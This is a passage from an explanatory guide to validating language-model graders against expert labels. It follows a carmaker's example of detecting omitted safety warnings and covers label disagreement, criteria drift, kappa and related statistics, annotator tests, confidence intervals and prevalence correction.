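Some disagreements arise because one expert missed a sentence, and others because the rubric has a gap. Suppose the manual warns that heavy rain can obstruct the cruise control's sensor, and the assistant tells the driver to "take extra care in the rain". One expert may count that as the warning, while another objects that it doesn't tell the driver the system could fail to detect the car ahead.

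A *majority vote* corrects slips well if they are rare and independent. But it discards the minority's reasons, and when the problem is an omission, the lone dissenter may be the only person who noticed it. In *adjudication*, a senior expert or a discussion settles each dispute. This takes more work per case, but it can establish why the experts disagreed, and often someone can look up the answer in the manual. But the adjudicator's own reading of the rubric decides every close case. A third option is to *keep the spread*, for instance by recording that two of three experts saw an omission. This preserves the uncertainty, but the carmaker still has to decide how to count such a transcript.

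In medicine, human raters can disagree widely. Li and colleagues cite results from MedHELM, a benchmark of medical tasks, in which clinicians' ratings agreed with one another at 0.43 on a scale where 1 is perfect. A panel of language models agreed with the clinicians at 0.47. Low agreement among clinicians limits how much agreement a grader can show, but it doesn't establish whether the clinicians made mistakes or the cases supported more than one answer.

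*Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) studies *rating indeterminacy*, in which a single rater can regard several labels as reasonable because the item lacks context or the rubric defines the property incompletely. Most studies use *forced choice*, in which the rater must pick one label. Guerdan and colleagues propose instead that the rater mark every label that could reasonably apply, which produces a *response set*.

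Suppose 20% of experts think only "omission" is a reasonable label for a transcript, 50% think only "sound" is, and 30% would accept either. "Omission" is then acceptable to 50% of the experts and "sound" to 80%. Under forced choice, if the experts who accept either label split evenly, 35% answer "omission" and 65% answer "sound". A majority vote labels the transcript "sound", although half of the experts would have accepted "omission". The same 35–65 split would appear if every expert accepted only one label and they disagreed about which. Guerdan and colleagues prove that response sets, meaning the labels each expert finds reasonable, can't be recovered from forced choices unless the instructions specify what to do when several labels apply.

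This can mislead a validation study in either direction. A grader might accept the same labels as the experts but choose "omission" where they choose "sound" when forced to pick one, and so appear to disagree with them. Another might match the experts' forced choices but differ from them on which labels are acceptable. To compare which labels the raters and the grader accept, Guerdan and colleagues take the share of raters who accept each label, subtract the share of the grader's repeated runs that accept it, and average the squared differences. If 90% of a grader's runs accepted "omission" for the transcript above and 20% accepted "sound", the squared differences would be 0.16 and 0.36.

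One study tested eight commercial models as graders on 11 tasks, including toxicity, relevance and factual consistency. Choosing a grader by its agreement with forced-choice labels sometimes led to one that performed as much as 30% worse. On the toxicity task, Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranked first under forced choice and Mistral Small ranked seventh. When the graders were measured against response sets, Mistral Small best reproduced people's decisions about which outputs to block.

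However, Guerdan and colleagues had to simulate the human response sets in this experiment because the datasets contained only forced choices. They assumed a probability that a person who picked the negative label would also have accepted the positive one, and varied it over the range they had measured in the models, which on one task ran from 0.10 to 0.53. When this probability was below about 0.2, the best forced-choice measure did nearly as well as theirs. The experiment shows that indeterminacy could seriously distort the choice of a grader, but we don't know how often it does so with real raters.

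Their first recommendation, which is inexpensive and doesn't depend on the simulation, is to include a "maybe" option in the rubric wherever possible and define exactly when to use it. Where that isn't possible, they recommend collecting response sets. If forced-choice labels already exist, experts can rate a small subset of items using both forced choices and response sets. In the experiments, 100 such items were almost as good as complete data. If only forced-choice labels are available, the study should at least compare the full distributions of labels instead of the majority labels.

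The carmaker then has to decide how to count a "maybe". Suppose 10 of the 200 sound answers could reasonably take either label, and the grader flagged 2 of them. For safety purposes, the carmaker might count all 10 as omissions. The grader has then caught 92 of 110 omissions, and its sensitivity drops from 90% to 84% although none of its verdicts has changed. Specificity rises slightly, to 99%. A validation report is therefore incomplete without this decision.

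### When the standard moves

A rubric can also change while people are using it. In *Who Validates the Validators?*, Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) watched nine industry practitioners use EvalGen, a tool that helps developers write graders. The practitioners marked outputs as good or bad while EvalGen generated candidate graders in the background. Grading outputs helped them work out their criteria, even though they needed criteria to grade. They refined the criteria as they saw more outputs, and some went back to change earlier grades. Shankar and colleagues call this *criteria drift* and conclude that nobody can settle all the criteria before looking at outputs.

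Results from nine people on one task can't show how common drift is. The carmaker's experts could still drift, even though their manual gives them a clearer standard than most rubrics do. An expert might accept "take extra care in the rain" in the first 50 transcripts, then read an answer that properly explains the sensor problem and start requiring that explanation in the rest. The first 50 labels would then follow a more lenient rule than the other 250. Because the grader has one fixed prompt, it would seem to make errors in one part of the set or the other.

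The experts can do most of their learning on a pilot batch that never enters the reference set. They label it, discuss their disagreements, revise the rubric and repeat until the rubric stops changing. If the rubric changes again during the real labelling, someone has to recheck every earlier transcript that the change affects. Shuffling the transcripts keeps any drift in the experts' standards from coinciding with a particular topic or model version. It also helps to repeat some early transcripts near the end, without telling the experts, and count how many labels change.

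### Keeping tuning and test items apart

Developers use human labels to improve a grader as well as to test it. They rewrite the prompt after reading the grader's mistakes, try several models, move a cut-off or paste labelled examples into the prompt. Each of these steps fits the grader to the transcripts they used, so its score on those transcripts will be higher than its score on new ones.

EvalGen, by design, uses a person's grades to choose among candidate graders and then displays a report card of how well the chosen ones match the same grades. The report card is helpful during development, but it can't count as a test. Suppose a developer tries 20 prompts on the same 100 omissions, each prompt has a true sensitivity of 90%, and their errors are independent. The best of the 20 will typically catch about 95 of the omissions, which overstates its true sensitivity by about five percentage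 points. Real prompts tend to fail on the same transcripts, which reduces this bias but doesn't eliminate it.

The carmaker should therefore split the labelled transcripts before tuning begins. If the 300 in the example are for testing, the developers need another set for tuning, and they could start with the pilot batch. A random split may not be enough, because two drivers can ask almost the same question about the same warning. All the transcripts about one warning should go in the same set.

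If the grader does badly on a test set and the developers change the prompt in response, they have used that set for tuning and need fresh transcripts to test the new prompt. For fine-tuned graders, Li and colleagues ask for independent validation on held-out data and a new assessment after every round of retraining.

### When the labels are wrong

Even careful experts make mistakes on questions with a single correct answer. For *TheoPhysEval*, Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) collected 50 unpublished research problems and their solutions from physicists. They converted the answers to numbers to avoid needing a language model for grading. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at first appeared to get several problems wrong. When Chandra and colleagues went back to the experts, they found subtle errors in the human solutions, and in each case Astra's answer matched the corrected solution. Astra's final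 score was 49 out of 50.

The physics audit found the same problem on a larger scale. Ansari and colleagues examined 308 apparent errors by AI models and attributed only 19 to the models. In 95 cases, the evaluator had rejected a correct answer, often because it was in a different but equivalent form. In the other 194, the benchmark had a wrong reference solution, an ambiguous question or a missing assumption. The audit excluded 86 of the 202 physics questions in Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark written by experts, for such faults. GPT-5.6-Sol scored 47% on all 202 questions and 79% on the remaining 116.

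Deciding whether an answer contains a warning is easier than research physics, so the carmaker's labels should have fewer errors. But even a few wrong labels matter when a grader is as good as the example grader. Suppose the experts recheck the 14 transcripts on which they and the grader disagree, and find that 2 of the 4 false alarms were real omissions and 3 of the 10 misses were sound answers. The grader has then caught 92 of 99 omissions, so its sensitivity rises from 90% to 93%. Its specificity rises to 99%.

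These corrections are legitimate, but they can only raise the grader's score, because the experts re-examined only the cases that counted against it. On four of the six benchmarks, Ansari and colleagues likewise audited only questions on which every attempt by GPT-5.6-Sol had been marked wrong. If the model gave a wrong answer that matched a wrong reference solution, the audit could not find the error.

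For the carmaker, the errors most likely to stay hidden are omissions that both the experts and the grader missed. They would be among the 196 answers that both marked as sound. If there were five of them, the grader's original sensitivity would be 90 out of 105, or 86%. To find them, new experts would have to reread those answers. Rereading all 196 would take one person about ten hours.

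## Measuring agreement with expert raters

Once the experts have frozen their labels, the carmaker runs the grader on the same 300 transcripts and compares the two sets of verdicts. Most studies summarize this comparison with one or two numbers. Rao and Callison-Burch surveyed 24 papers on graders and found that the choice of metric depended mostly on the type of output. Researchers tended to report several correlations for graded scores, and accuracy, F1 or kappa for yes-or-no verdicts and preferences. They almost never explained how they counted ties, invalid answers or cases the grader declined to judge.

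### Accuracy, kappa and phi

Call the flagged omissions TP, the misses FN, the false alarms FP and the sound answers that the grader passed TN. In these terms, the grader's *accuracy* over all N transcripts is:

accuracy = (TP + TN) / N = (90 + 196) / 300 = 0.953

Two raters will agree on some transcripts by luck, and *Cohen's kappa* corrects for this. It compares the observed agreement, p<sub>o</sub>, with the agreement p<sub>e</sub> that would result if both raters kept their own share of positives but assigned them at random:

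κ = (p<sub>o</sub> − p<sub>e</sub>) / (1 − p<sub>e</sub>)

The experts found omissions in 33.3% of the transcripts, and the grader flagged 31.3%. At those rates, random verdicts would agree on "omission" in 10.4% of transcripts and on "sound" in 45.8%, so the agreement expected by chance, p<sub>e</sub>, is 0.562. Kappa is then (0.953 − 0.562) / (1 − 0.562), or 0.89, which means the grader's agreement with the experts is 89% of the way from chance to perfect.

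The *phi coefficient* is the correlation between the two sets of verdicts when 1 stands for "omission" and 0 for "sound":

φ = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √[(TP + FN)(FP + TN)(TP + FP)(FN + TN)]

For the example, this is (17,640 − 40) / 19,679, which is also 0.89.

When both labels are binary, phi equals several other coefficients. It is Pearson's correlation computed on zeros and ones, which machine-learning researchers call the Matthews correlation coefficient. Spearman's correlation is Pearson's applied to ranks, and ranking only two values just rescales them, which leaves the correlation unchanged. Kendall's tau-b counts the pairs of transcripts that the grader and the experts put in the same order, minus the pairs they put in opposite orders. Each flagged omission paired with a passed sound answer is in the same order, and each miss paired with a false alarm is in opposite orders. The difference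 is 90 × 196 − 10 × 4, which is phi's numerator, and tau-b's correction for ties gives phi's denominator.

A study that reports all five coefficients on yes-or-no verdicts therefore has only one piece of evidence, and Rao and Callison-Burch advise reporting at most one. They found no clear case of this mistake in their survey, since the papers with several correlations used them on graded scores, where the coefficients differ.

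The gap between kappa and phi reflects how far the grader's rate of positives differs from the experts' rate. After cancelling a factor of 2, the two statistics have the same numerator, and their denominators match only when the grader flags the same share of transcripts as the experts. Otherwise kappa is closer to zero. In the example the gap is only 0.001. The gap can be small even when the grader makes many errors. With 50 misses and 50 false alarms, the grader would still flag 100 transcripts, as many as the experts, and kappa and phi would both be 0.25.

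### Ratings, scores and larger panels

Plain kappa treats all disagreements alike, which wastes information when the categories have an order. *Weighted kappa* assigns each disagreement a penalty:

κ<sub>w</sub> = 1 − Σ w<sub>ij</sub> o<sub>ij</sub> / Σ w<sub>ij</sub> e<sub>ij</sub>

Here o<sub>ij</sub> is the share of transcripts that the experts put in category i and the grader put in category j, e<sub>ij</sub> is the share expected by chance, and w<sub>ij</sub> is the penalty. With quadratic weights, the penalty is (i − j)², so a two-step disagreement is penalized four times as much as a one-step disagreement.

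Suppose the rubric had three grades (full warning, partial warning and no warning) and the experts gave each grade to 100 transcripts. One grader marks 15 of the full warnings as partial and 15 of the partial warnings as full. Another marks 15 of the full warnings as no warning and 15 of the transcripts with no warning as full. Both have an unweighted kappa of 0.85. With quadratic weights, the first grader, whose errors are milder, scores 0.93 and the second scores 0.70.

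*Krippendorff's alpha* is useful when there are more than two raters or when some ratings are missing:

α = 1 − D<sub>o</sub> / D<sub>e</sub>

D<sub>o</sub> is the average disagreement between two ratings of the same item, and D<sub>e</sub> is the average disagreement between two ratings drawn at random from the whole dataset. The researcher chooses how to measure disagreement, so alpha works for categories, ordered grades and numbers. For the 300 transcripts, alpha is 0.89, like kappa. However, alpha describes a whole panel, so if the carmaker adds the grader to a panel of three experts, alpha may stay fairly high because the experts agree with one another.

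The following choices are close to those that Rao and Callison-Burch recommend:

| Output | Suitable statistics |
|---|---|
| Yes-or-no verdict | Accuracy, F1, Cohen's kappa, and phi if wanted |
| Preference between two outputs | The same, with a stated rule for ties |
| Rating on a short scale | Weighted kappa, or alpha with an ordered distance |
| Continuous score | Pearson, Spearman and Kendall, which now measure different things |
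| Verdict with an option to abstain | Kappa on three categories with stated weights, or a stated conversion to two |

Correlation does not detect a constant offset between a grader's scores and the experts' scores, which matters if a developer applies a cut-off. A grader that scores every answer exactly 0.2 too high has a perfect Pearson correlation with the experts, yet it will pass answers that the experts scored just below the cut-off.

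### Why kappa falls when faults are rare

Suppose the carmaker now runs the same grader on 20,000 transcripts, 1% of which omit a warning. With a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 98%, it flags 180 of the 200 omissions and 396 of the 19,800 sound answers. Accuracy rises to 0.98, but kappa drops to 0.46.

The grader has not changed, but the agreement expected by chance is higher. The grader's verdicts and the true labels are both "sound" nearly all the time, so random verdicts would now match in 96.2% of cases. That leaves 3.8 percentage points between chance and perfect agreement, and the grader's 416 errors account for 2.1 of them. On the reference set, errors accounted for 4.7 of 43.8 points.

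Here is the same grader at other prevalences:

| Prevalence | Accuracy | Kappa | Phi |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.94 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| 33% | 0.95 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| 10% | 0.97 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| 2% | 0.98 | 0.61 | 0.65 |
| 1% | 0.98 | 0.46 | 0.52 |
| 0.1% | 0.98 | 0.08 | 0.19 |

Statisticians call this combination of high agreement and low kappa the *kappa paradox*. It also occurs among safety graders. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) compared graders with one another and found several cases in which a high percentage of verdicts matched but chance-corrected agreement was near zero or negative.

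A program that passed all 20,000 transcripts without reading them would have an accuracy of 0.99, higher than the grader's, and a kappa of 0, so accuracy is not the more trustworthy measure. The low kappa also reflects a real nuisance, since only 31% of the grader's flags are now right. But the carmaker can't tell from it whether the grader has become worse at finding omissions. Two kappas are comparable only if they come from sets with similar prevalence, so a kappa of 0.89 on an enriched reference set doesn't predict kappa in ordinary use.

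### When the grader can abstain

Many rubrics let the grader answer "cannot assess". Rao and Callison-Burch describe three ways to handle those answers and argue that each measures something different. Excluding them measures agreement on the cases that both the grader and the experts judged. Recoding them as negatives measures agreement on positives against everything else, which removes the distinction between "no" and "cannot assess". Keeping them as a third category also measures whether the grader and the experts agree on which cases cannot be assessed. In their worked example of 100 judgements, the three treatments give accuracies of 0.71, 0.70 and 0.60 and kappas of 0.42, 0.39 and 0.37.

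For a safety study the differences can be more awkward. Suppose the example grader abstains on 20 transcripts that it previously passed, 6 of them omissions and 14 of them sound. The experts never abstain. The carmaker could count the abstentions in at least four ways:

| Treatment of the 20 abstentions | Misses | False alarms | Accuracy | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave them out | 4 of 94 | 4 of 186 | 0.97 | 0.94 |
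| Count them as passes | 10 of 100 | 4 of 200 | 0.95 | 0.89 |
| Count them as flags | 4 of 100 | 18 of 200 | 0.93 | 0.84 |
| Keep them as a third verdict | 4, plus 6 not assessed | 4, plus 14 not assessed | 0.91 | 0.81 |

The agreement figures should treat abstentions the way they are handled in practice. If engineers read the transcripts on which the grader abstains, those abstentions should count as flags. Kappa is then lower than if nobody read them, even though six fewer omissions go undetected. Excluding abstentions gives the most favorable result, but it doesn't represent either process.

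The checklist that Rao and Callison-Burch propose has eleven items, and nearly all of them need only the counts that a validation study already has. In condensed form, a study should:

- name the type of output before any statistic;
- give accuracy together with kappa, and no more than one of the five equivalent coefficients;
- publish the confusion matrix, or at least precision (the share of flags that are right) and recall (another name for sensitivity);
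- list any criterion on which the experts or the grader gave only one answer, with its counts, because phi is undefined there;
- state how it treated abstentions, ties and invalid answers, how often each occurred, and what share of cases remained if it left some out;
- give the weights behind any statistic on three or more categories;
- make clear whether it pooled all verdicts, averaged over criteria or first combined the verdicts on each item;
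- for a panel of graders, report one measure of their agreement with each other and a separate matrix for each grader.

For the carmaker, the matrix is the most important item, since someone who has it can calculate the other figures for yes-or-no verdicts.

### Comparing the grader with a second expert

A kappa of 0.6 might be poor if experts nearly always agree on the task, but respectable if they often disagree. Researchers therefore calculate kappa between two experts as well and treat it as a ceiling, or at least a benchmark. *Judge's Verdict* (2025) counts a grader as human-like if its average kappa is within one standard deviation of the human raters' average, which was 0.801. The graders that qualified scored between 0.781 and 0.816.

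Comparing a grader with a second expert is fair only if both are measured against the same standard. Suppose three experts each overlook one omission in ten, independently, and the grader does too. On transcripts with an omission, two experts agree with each other 82% of the time. The grader agrees with the majority vote of all three 88% of the time, because the vote removes most of the individual experts' errors. The grader therefore appears more reliable than the experts, although it overlooks omissions at the same rate as each of them.

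In *What Users Cannot See* (2026), a study of emotional support from chatbots, the two experts agreed with each other at a weighted kappa of 0.40 on the dimension they found hardest, while two graders agreed with the experts' average at 0.63 and 0.65. The paper warns against concluding from this that the graders did better than the experts. The 0.40 is also imprecise, with a confidence interval from 0.04 to 0.64 based on 60 double-rated items.

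*Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) examines a benchmark of medical conversations. It cites agreement of 55% to 75%, both between physicians and between the grader and physicians. It also cites a macro F1 of 0.709 for GPT-4.1 as the grader, which is the average of the F1 for criteria that a response met and the F1 for criteria it did not meet. Physicians disagreed on 22.5% of the 29,511 cases analysed, most of which had two physicians. Since physicians marked 77% of criteria as met, random marking at that rate would produce disagreement in about 35% of two-physician cases. The observed rate of 22.5% therefore implies a kappa of a little under 0.4, so a grader can match the physicians without being very reliable.

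*PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) tests whether AI agents can replicate machine-learning research, using thousands of pass-or-fail criteria. Starace and colleagues checked their language-model graders against human grades of replication attempts for five papers. OpenAI's o3-mini reached an F1 of 0.83 at $66 per paper, and the larger o1 reached 0.84 at $830 per paper. Random marking scored 0.49. They treated the human grades as correct, so the scores measure agreement with those grades, and we can't tell from them whether a second expert would have agreed more closely.

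Other benchmarks report both sides of the comparison. *GDPval* (2025) has experts choose between pieces of professional work. In *PanCanBench*, Zhao, Damle and colleagues (2026) adapted HealthBench's approach to patients' questions about pancreatic cancer and had two oncology fellows grade 424 criteria. *FinResearchBench II* (2026) compares three models with three financial analysts on 4,052 items. *BLUEX v2* (2026) covers written answers to Brazilian university entrance exams, and *MKA* (2026) covers professional tasks with objective criteria such as computed values and required fields.

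| Benchmark | Statistic | Grader and expert | Expert and expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| *GDPval* | Raw agreement | 66% | 71% |
| *PanCanBench* | Cohen's kappa | 0.53 | 0.52 |
| *FinResearchBench II* | Mean kappa | 0.69 | 0.62 |
| *BLUEX v2* | Cohen's kappa | 0.69 and 0.64 | 0.82 |
| *MKA* | Raw agreement | 96.2% | 99.8% |

On four of the five benchmarks, graders do as well as experts or better where experts agree only moderately with each other, and worse where experts agree well. *GDPval* is the exception, since its experts agree on only 71% of comparisons and the grader still does worse. Low agreement between experts may be easier for a grader to match, but five benchmarks are too few to show this. On PanCanBench, the grader scored slightly higher than the fellows on kappa but lower on F1 (0.838 against 0.855), and differences that small are probably noise.

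High agreement percentages can obscure a large difference in disagreement rates. *MKA* describes its grader as reaching 96.4% of the human ceiling, but the grader disagrees with experts 3.8% of the time, about 19 times the 0.2% rate at which experts disagree with each other.

The grader in the Brazilian study mostly erred by accepting answers that the human reviewers rejected. *BLUEX v2* calls this the preferable direction of error for a benchmark that ranks models, but it would be the worse one for the carmaker, because a lenient grader misses omissions. Using a panel of models does not always help. In *FinResearchBench II*, the three models agreed with each other, and so did the three analysts, on 2,867 items. On 38 of those, the models gave the opposite answer to the analysts.

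### The alternative annotator test

A carmaker that compares two kappas must still decide how close they need to be. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, by Calderon, Reichart and Dror, describes a procedure that gives a yes-or-no answer to whether the grader represents a group of human raters about as well as one member of the group does. It needs at least three people who label the same items, and 50 to 100 items are usually enough. The cheaper labelling arrangement of two readers and an adjudicator would therefore not supply enough labels.

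With three experts, the test runs as follows:

1. Set one expert aside. For each transcript, calculate the share of the other two experts whose label matches the grader's, and the share whose label matches the absent expert's.
2. Count how often the grader's share is at least as high as the expert's, and how often the expert's is at least as high as the grader's. Ties count for both. Call the two proportions ρ<sub>f</sub> and ρ<sub>h</sub>.
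3. Use a t-test to check whether ρ<sub>f</sub> is significantly greater than ρ<sub>h</sub> − ε. The allowance ε reflects how much cheaper the grader is than a person. The suggested values are 0.2 for experts, 0.15 for trained annotators and 0.1 for crowdworkers.
4. Repeat this with each of the other experts set aside, and correct the results for having run several tests.
5. Calculate the *winning rate*, the share of experts against whom the grader succeeded. If it is at least 0.5, the grader passes.

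Calderon and colleagues recommend ranking graders by their average ρ<sub>f</sub> over all the experts, which doesn't depend on ε. They tested six models on ten datasets. At least one model passed with some prompt on nine of the datasets, but success varied even within a dataset. For images of skin lesions, every model tested passed on colour features, but the models struggled with shape features.

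This is better than quoting a kappa and calling it "substantial", because it accounts for disagreement among the experts and makes the tolerance explicit. Since ties count for both sides, ρ<sub>h</sub> − ρ<sub>f</sub> is the share of transcripts on which the expert does strictly better minus the share on which the grader does. But the tolerance is generous, since an ε of 0.2 allows the grader to do worse than the expert on a net 20% of transcripts, less a margin for sampling error.

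Suppose three experts agree perfectly on 100 transcripts, of which 10 contain an omission. A program that marks every transcript as free of omissions without reading it ties with the experts on 90 and loses on 10. Its net loss of 10% is significantly below 20%, so it passes the test without finding any omissions. Something similar happened with the SummEval summaries, where nearly all the human scores for consistency were 5s. Mistral-v3, whose scores correlated only weakly with people's across the dataset, passed on consistency because it too gave mostly 5s. Calderon and colleagues propose reweighting the items when labels are this lopsided. They also say that the choice of ε should reflect the consequences of mistakes, and a carmaker would have good reason to set it far below 0.2.

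*AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) describes a successor that works when different people label different items, as long as each item has at least three labels. The test repeatedly draws three human labels per item, replaces one with the grader's, and checks whether Krippendorff's alpha falls too far. By default, disagreement may grow by at most 10%, so the test is strictest where experts agree most. The program that passes every item would fail this test, since replacing one perfect expert with it would cut alpha from 1 to about 0.46.

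Graders passed in 71 of 201 combinations across 18 models and 20 datasets when the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning. One image dataset had independently known answers, which made it possible to check the test itself. The test passed eight of the nine combinations of model and prompt that were at least as accurate as people, and none of the 36 that were less accurate.

Both tests measure the grader against the particular people who labelled the data. Weak annotators are easier to match, and Omar and colleagues advise against using their test when human agreement is below 0.2, since a grader that answers at random can begin to pass when agreement is below 0.1. They also acknowledge that any test based on human labels is vulnerable to a bias that the people and the model share. If the experts and the grader all overlook the same kind of warning, their agreement will make the grader look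 better than it is.

### Why agreement doesn't reveal the number of missed faults

Kappa doesn't show whether a grader's errors are misses or false alarms. On the reference set, the example grader has a kappa of 0.89, but so would a grader that misses none of the omissions and raises 15 false alarms, or one that misses 14 omissions and raises no false alarms.

The problem gets worse when omissions are rare. In the run of 20,000 transcripts, compare the example grader with a much more timid one that flags only 60 of the 200 omissions but never raises a false alarm:

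| | Example grader | Timid grader |
|---|---|---|
| Omissions missed | 20 | 140 |
| False alarms | 396 | 0 |
| Accuracy | 0.979 | 0.993 |
| Kappa | 0.456 | 0.459 |
| Phi | 0.52 | 0.55 |

The timid grader scores better on all three statistics, even though it misses seven times as many omissions. To work out how many omissions a grader will miss, the carmaker needs the number of transcripts, the share that contain an omission, and the grader's sensitivity. The example grader misses 10% of omissions, so it would miss 20,000 × 1% × 10% = 20.

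## Estimating and reporting the grader's error rates

The estimate of 20 missed omissions in 20,000 transcripts relies on a sensitivity of 90%, which the carmaker measured on only 100 omissions. With a different 100, the grader might have caught 86 or 94. A validation report should therefore give a range for each error rate and for any failure rate calculated from the grader's flags. The range for a failure rate can be wider than the rate itself.

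### Intervals and sample sizes

A 95% *confidence interval* comes from a procedure that captures the true value in about 95% of studies. For a proportion such as sensitivity, the *exact* interval uses the binomial distribution directly. The grader caught 90 of 100 omissions, so the interval for its sensitivity runs from 0.82 to 0.95. The lower limit is the sensitivity at which a grader would have a 2.5% chance of catching 90 or more, and the upper limit is the sensitivity at which it would have a 2.5% chance of catching 90 or fewer. The grader passed 196 of 200 sound answers, so the interval for its specificity runs from 0.95 to 0.99.

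In a run of 20,000 transcripts with 200 omissions, the sensitivity interval implies 10 to 35 misses. The specificity interval implies about 110 to 1,000 false alarms, which would take 5 to 50 hours to read at three minutes each.

Halving the margin of error takes about four times as many labels. At a sensitivity of 90%, roughly 140 omissions give a margin of ±5 percentage points, and 860 give a margin of ±2.

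A perfect score also leaves some uncertainty. Suppose the carmaker collects 300 omissions and the grader catches them all. A grader with a true miss rate of 1% would catch all 300 about 5% of the time, since 0.99<sup>300</sup> is about 0.05. By the *rule of three*, when a grader misses none of n positives, the 95% upper limit on its miss rate is about 3/n. The limit is 3% for 100 omissions and 1% for 300, and a single miss among the 300 would raise it to 1.6%.

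To show that the miss rate is below 0.1%, the carmaker would need the grader to catch 3,000 omissions without missing any. If one in ten transcripts about features with a warning contains an omission, experts would have to read 30,000 transcripts to find that many, which would take 1,500 hours.

### Why repeated items count for less

These calculations treat the 100 omissions as independent tests. They would not be independent if they involved only 20 warnings, with five transcripts for each. If the grader fails to detect that a particular warning is missing, it will probably fail on all five transcripts, so the 10 misses could come from just two warnings. The grader would then have succeeded on 18 of 20 warnings, which gives an exact interval of 68% to 99%.

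Results within a group are usually only partly alike. Survey statisticians measure the loss of information with the *design effect*, 1 + (k − 1)ρ, where k is the number of items in each group and ρ is the correlation between two results from the same group. With five transcripts per warning and a correlation of 0.5, the design effect is 3. The 100 omissions provide about as much information as 33 independent ones, and the margin of error on sensitivity grows from 6 points to 10.

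Running the grader ten times on each transcript doesn't help much either. It produces 1,000 verdicts on omissions and shows how much the grader varies between runs, but there are still only 100 omissions.

One remedy is to resample whole groups. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) does this in a study where a language model judged whether points made by two reviewers of a scientific paper were similar. The model classified 65,704 pairs of points from 82 papers. To get an interval for the share of similar pairs, the researchers drew 82 papers at random with replacement, recalculated the share and repeated this 10,000 times. All the pairs from a paper whose reviewers agreed a lot thus entered or left the calculation together. The carmaker could do the same with warnings.

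However, the study treated the 164 human-labelled pairs as independent by drawing the model's sensitivity and specificity from ordinary binomial distributions. If many of those pairs came from the same few papers, the interval is still too narrow.

### Correcting the failure rate

In the run of 20,000 transcripts, 1% omit a warning, but the grader flags 576, or 2.9%, and 31% of those flags are correct. An ordinary confidence interval around the raw rate would run from about 2.6% to 3.1%. It excludes the true rate of 1% because it accounts for sampling variation but not for the grader's errors.

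If the carmaker knows the error rates, it can work backwards from the flags to the true rate. Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for medical screening tests, and Lee and colleagues adapted it to graders. Let p be the share of transcripts that the grader flags, π the true prevalence, Se the sensitivity and Sp the specificity. Flags come from omissions that the grader catches and from sound answers that it wrongly flags:

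p = Se × π + (1 − Sp) × (1 − π)

Solving for π gives the *Rogan–Gladen estimate*:

π = (p + Sp − 1) / (Se + Sp − 1)

In the example this is (0.0288 + 0.98 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.98 − 1), or 0.0088 / 0.88, which is 1.0%.

Lee and colleagues write the formula in terms of θ, the share of correct answers, which equals 1 − π. Their positive class is "correct", so their q<sub>1</sub> is the specificity here and their q<sub>0</sub> is the sensitivity.

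The raw rate is right on average when misses and false alarms cancel out, which for the example grader happens at a prevalence of 0.02 / 0.12, or one in six. It overstates failures at lower prevalences and understates them at higher ones. Fixing half of an assistant's faults reduces the raw rate by less than half. If the omission rate fell from 1% to 0.5%, the raw rate would fall only from 2.9% to 2.4%.

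The corrected rate depends heavily on a few labels. The carmaker found 4 false alarms among 200 sound answers. The corrected rate would have been 2.1% with 2 false alarms and −0.1%, which is impossible, with 6. The estimate turns negative whenever the share of transcripts the grader flags is smaller than its measured false-alarm rate.

*Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) uses a grader to detect recommended items that aren't in a catalogue. For the MovieLens film catalogue, the specificity estimate relied on only three labels, and three of the four corrected rates came out below zero. The paper describes the correction as unusable for this catalogue. The reviewing study sets negative estimates to zero, which makes them possible values but adds no information about the true rates.

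### How uncertain the corrected rate is

To find the variance of the corrected rate, Lee and colleagues use the *delta method*. It takes each estimated input, works out how much a small change in it would move the result, and multiplies the input's variance by the square of that amount. Write J for Se + Sp − 1. A small change in p moves the result by 1/J times as much, a change in specificity by (1 − π)/J, and a change in sensitivity by −π/J. If the labelled transcripts are separate from the ones being measured, the variances add up:

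Var(π) ≈ [p(1 − p)/n + (1 − π)² Sp(1 − Sp)/m<sub>neg</sub> + π² Se(1 − Se)/m<sub>pos</sub>] / J²

Here n is the number of transcripts that only the grader judged, m<sub>neg</sub> is the number of answers labelled sound, and m<sub>pos</sub> is the number labelled as omissions. In the example, the three terms in the numerator are 0.0000014, 0.0000960 and 0.0000001. Dividing their sum by 0.88² and taking the square root gives a standard error of 1.12 percentage points. The simple 95% interval is 1.0% plus or minus 2.2 points, a margin more than twice the rate.

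About 98% of the variance comes from the specificity term. Grading millions more transcripts would reduce the margin only from 2.20 to 2.18 points. More omissions would hardly reduce it either, since few of the 20,000 transcripts contain one.

The denominator is *Youden's J*, which is 1 for a perfect grader and 0 for one that flags at random. According to *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026), a small J makes the correction unstable and can widen the interval sharply. A grader with a sensitivity of 60% and a specificity of 70% has a J of 0.3, so the formula multiplies any error in the flag rate by more than three.

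The simple interval includes negative rates. Lee and colleagues recommend an adjusted version, which adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure when estimating each of the two error rates, and about two of each when estimating the flag rate. It also shifts the centre slightly and cuts off impossible values. In the example, the adjusted interval runs from 0 to about 2.9%. The carmaker therefore can't rule out that the assistant never omits a warning, or that it omits them at almost three times the estimated rate.

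Experts would have to label about 5,400 sound answers, which would take 270 hours, to bring the simple margin down to half a point. A formula can divide a fixed labelling budget between the two classes so that the interval is as short as possible. Lee and colleagues suggest labelling a pilot of about ten items per class, estimating the two error rates from it and using those estimates to allocate the rest. In the example, a set of 300 divided by the formula would contain only about 19 omissions and 281 sound answers, and the margin would shrink from 2.2 points to 1.9.

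That allocation is reasonable for estimating a failure rate but bad for safety work. If the grader caught 17 of 19 omissions, the interval for its sensitivity would run from 67% to 99%, so the carmaker could not tell whether the grader misses 1% of omissions or 33%.

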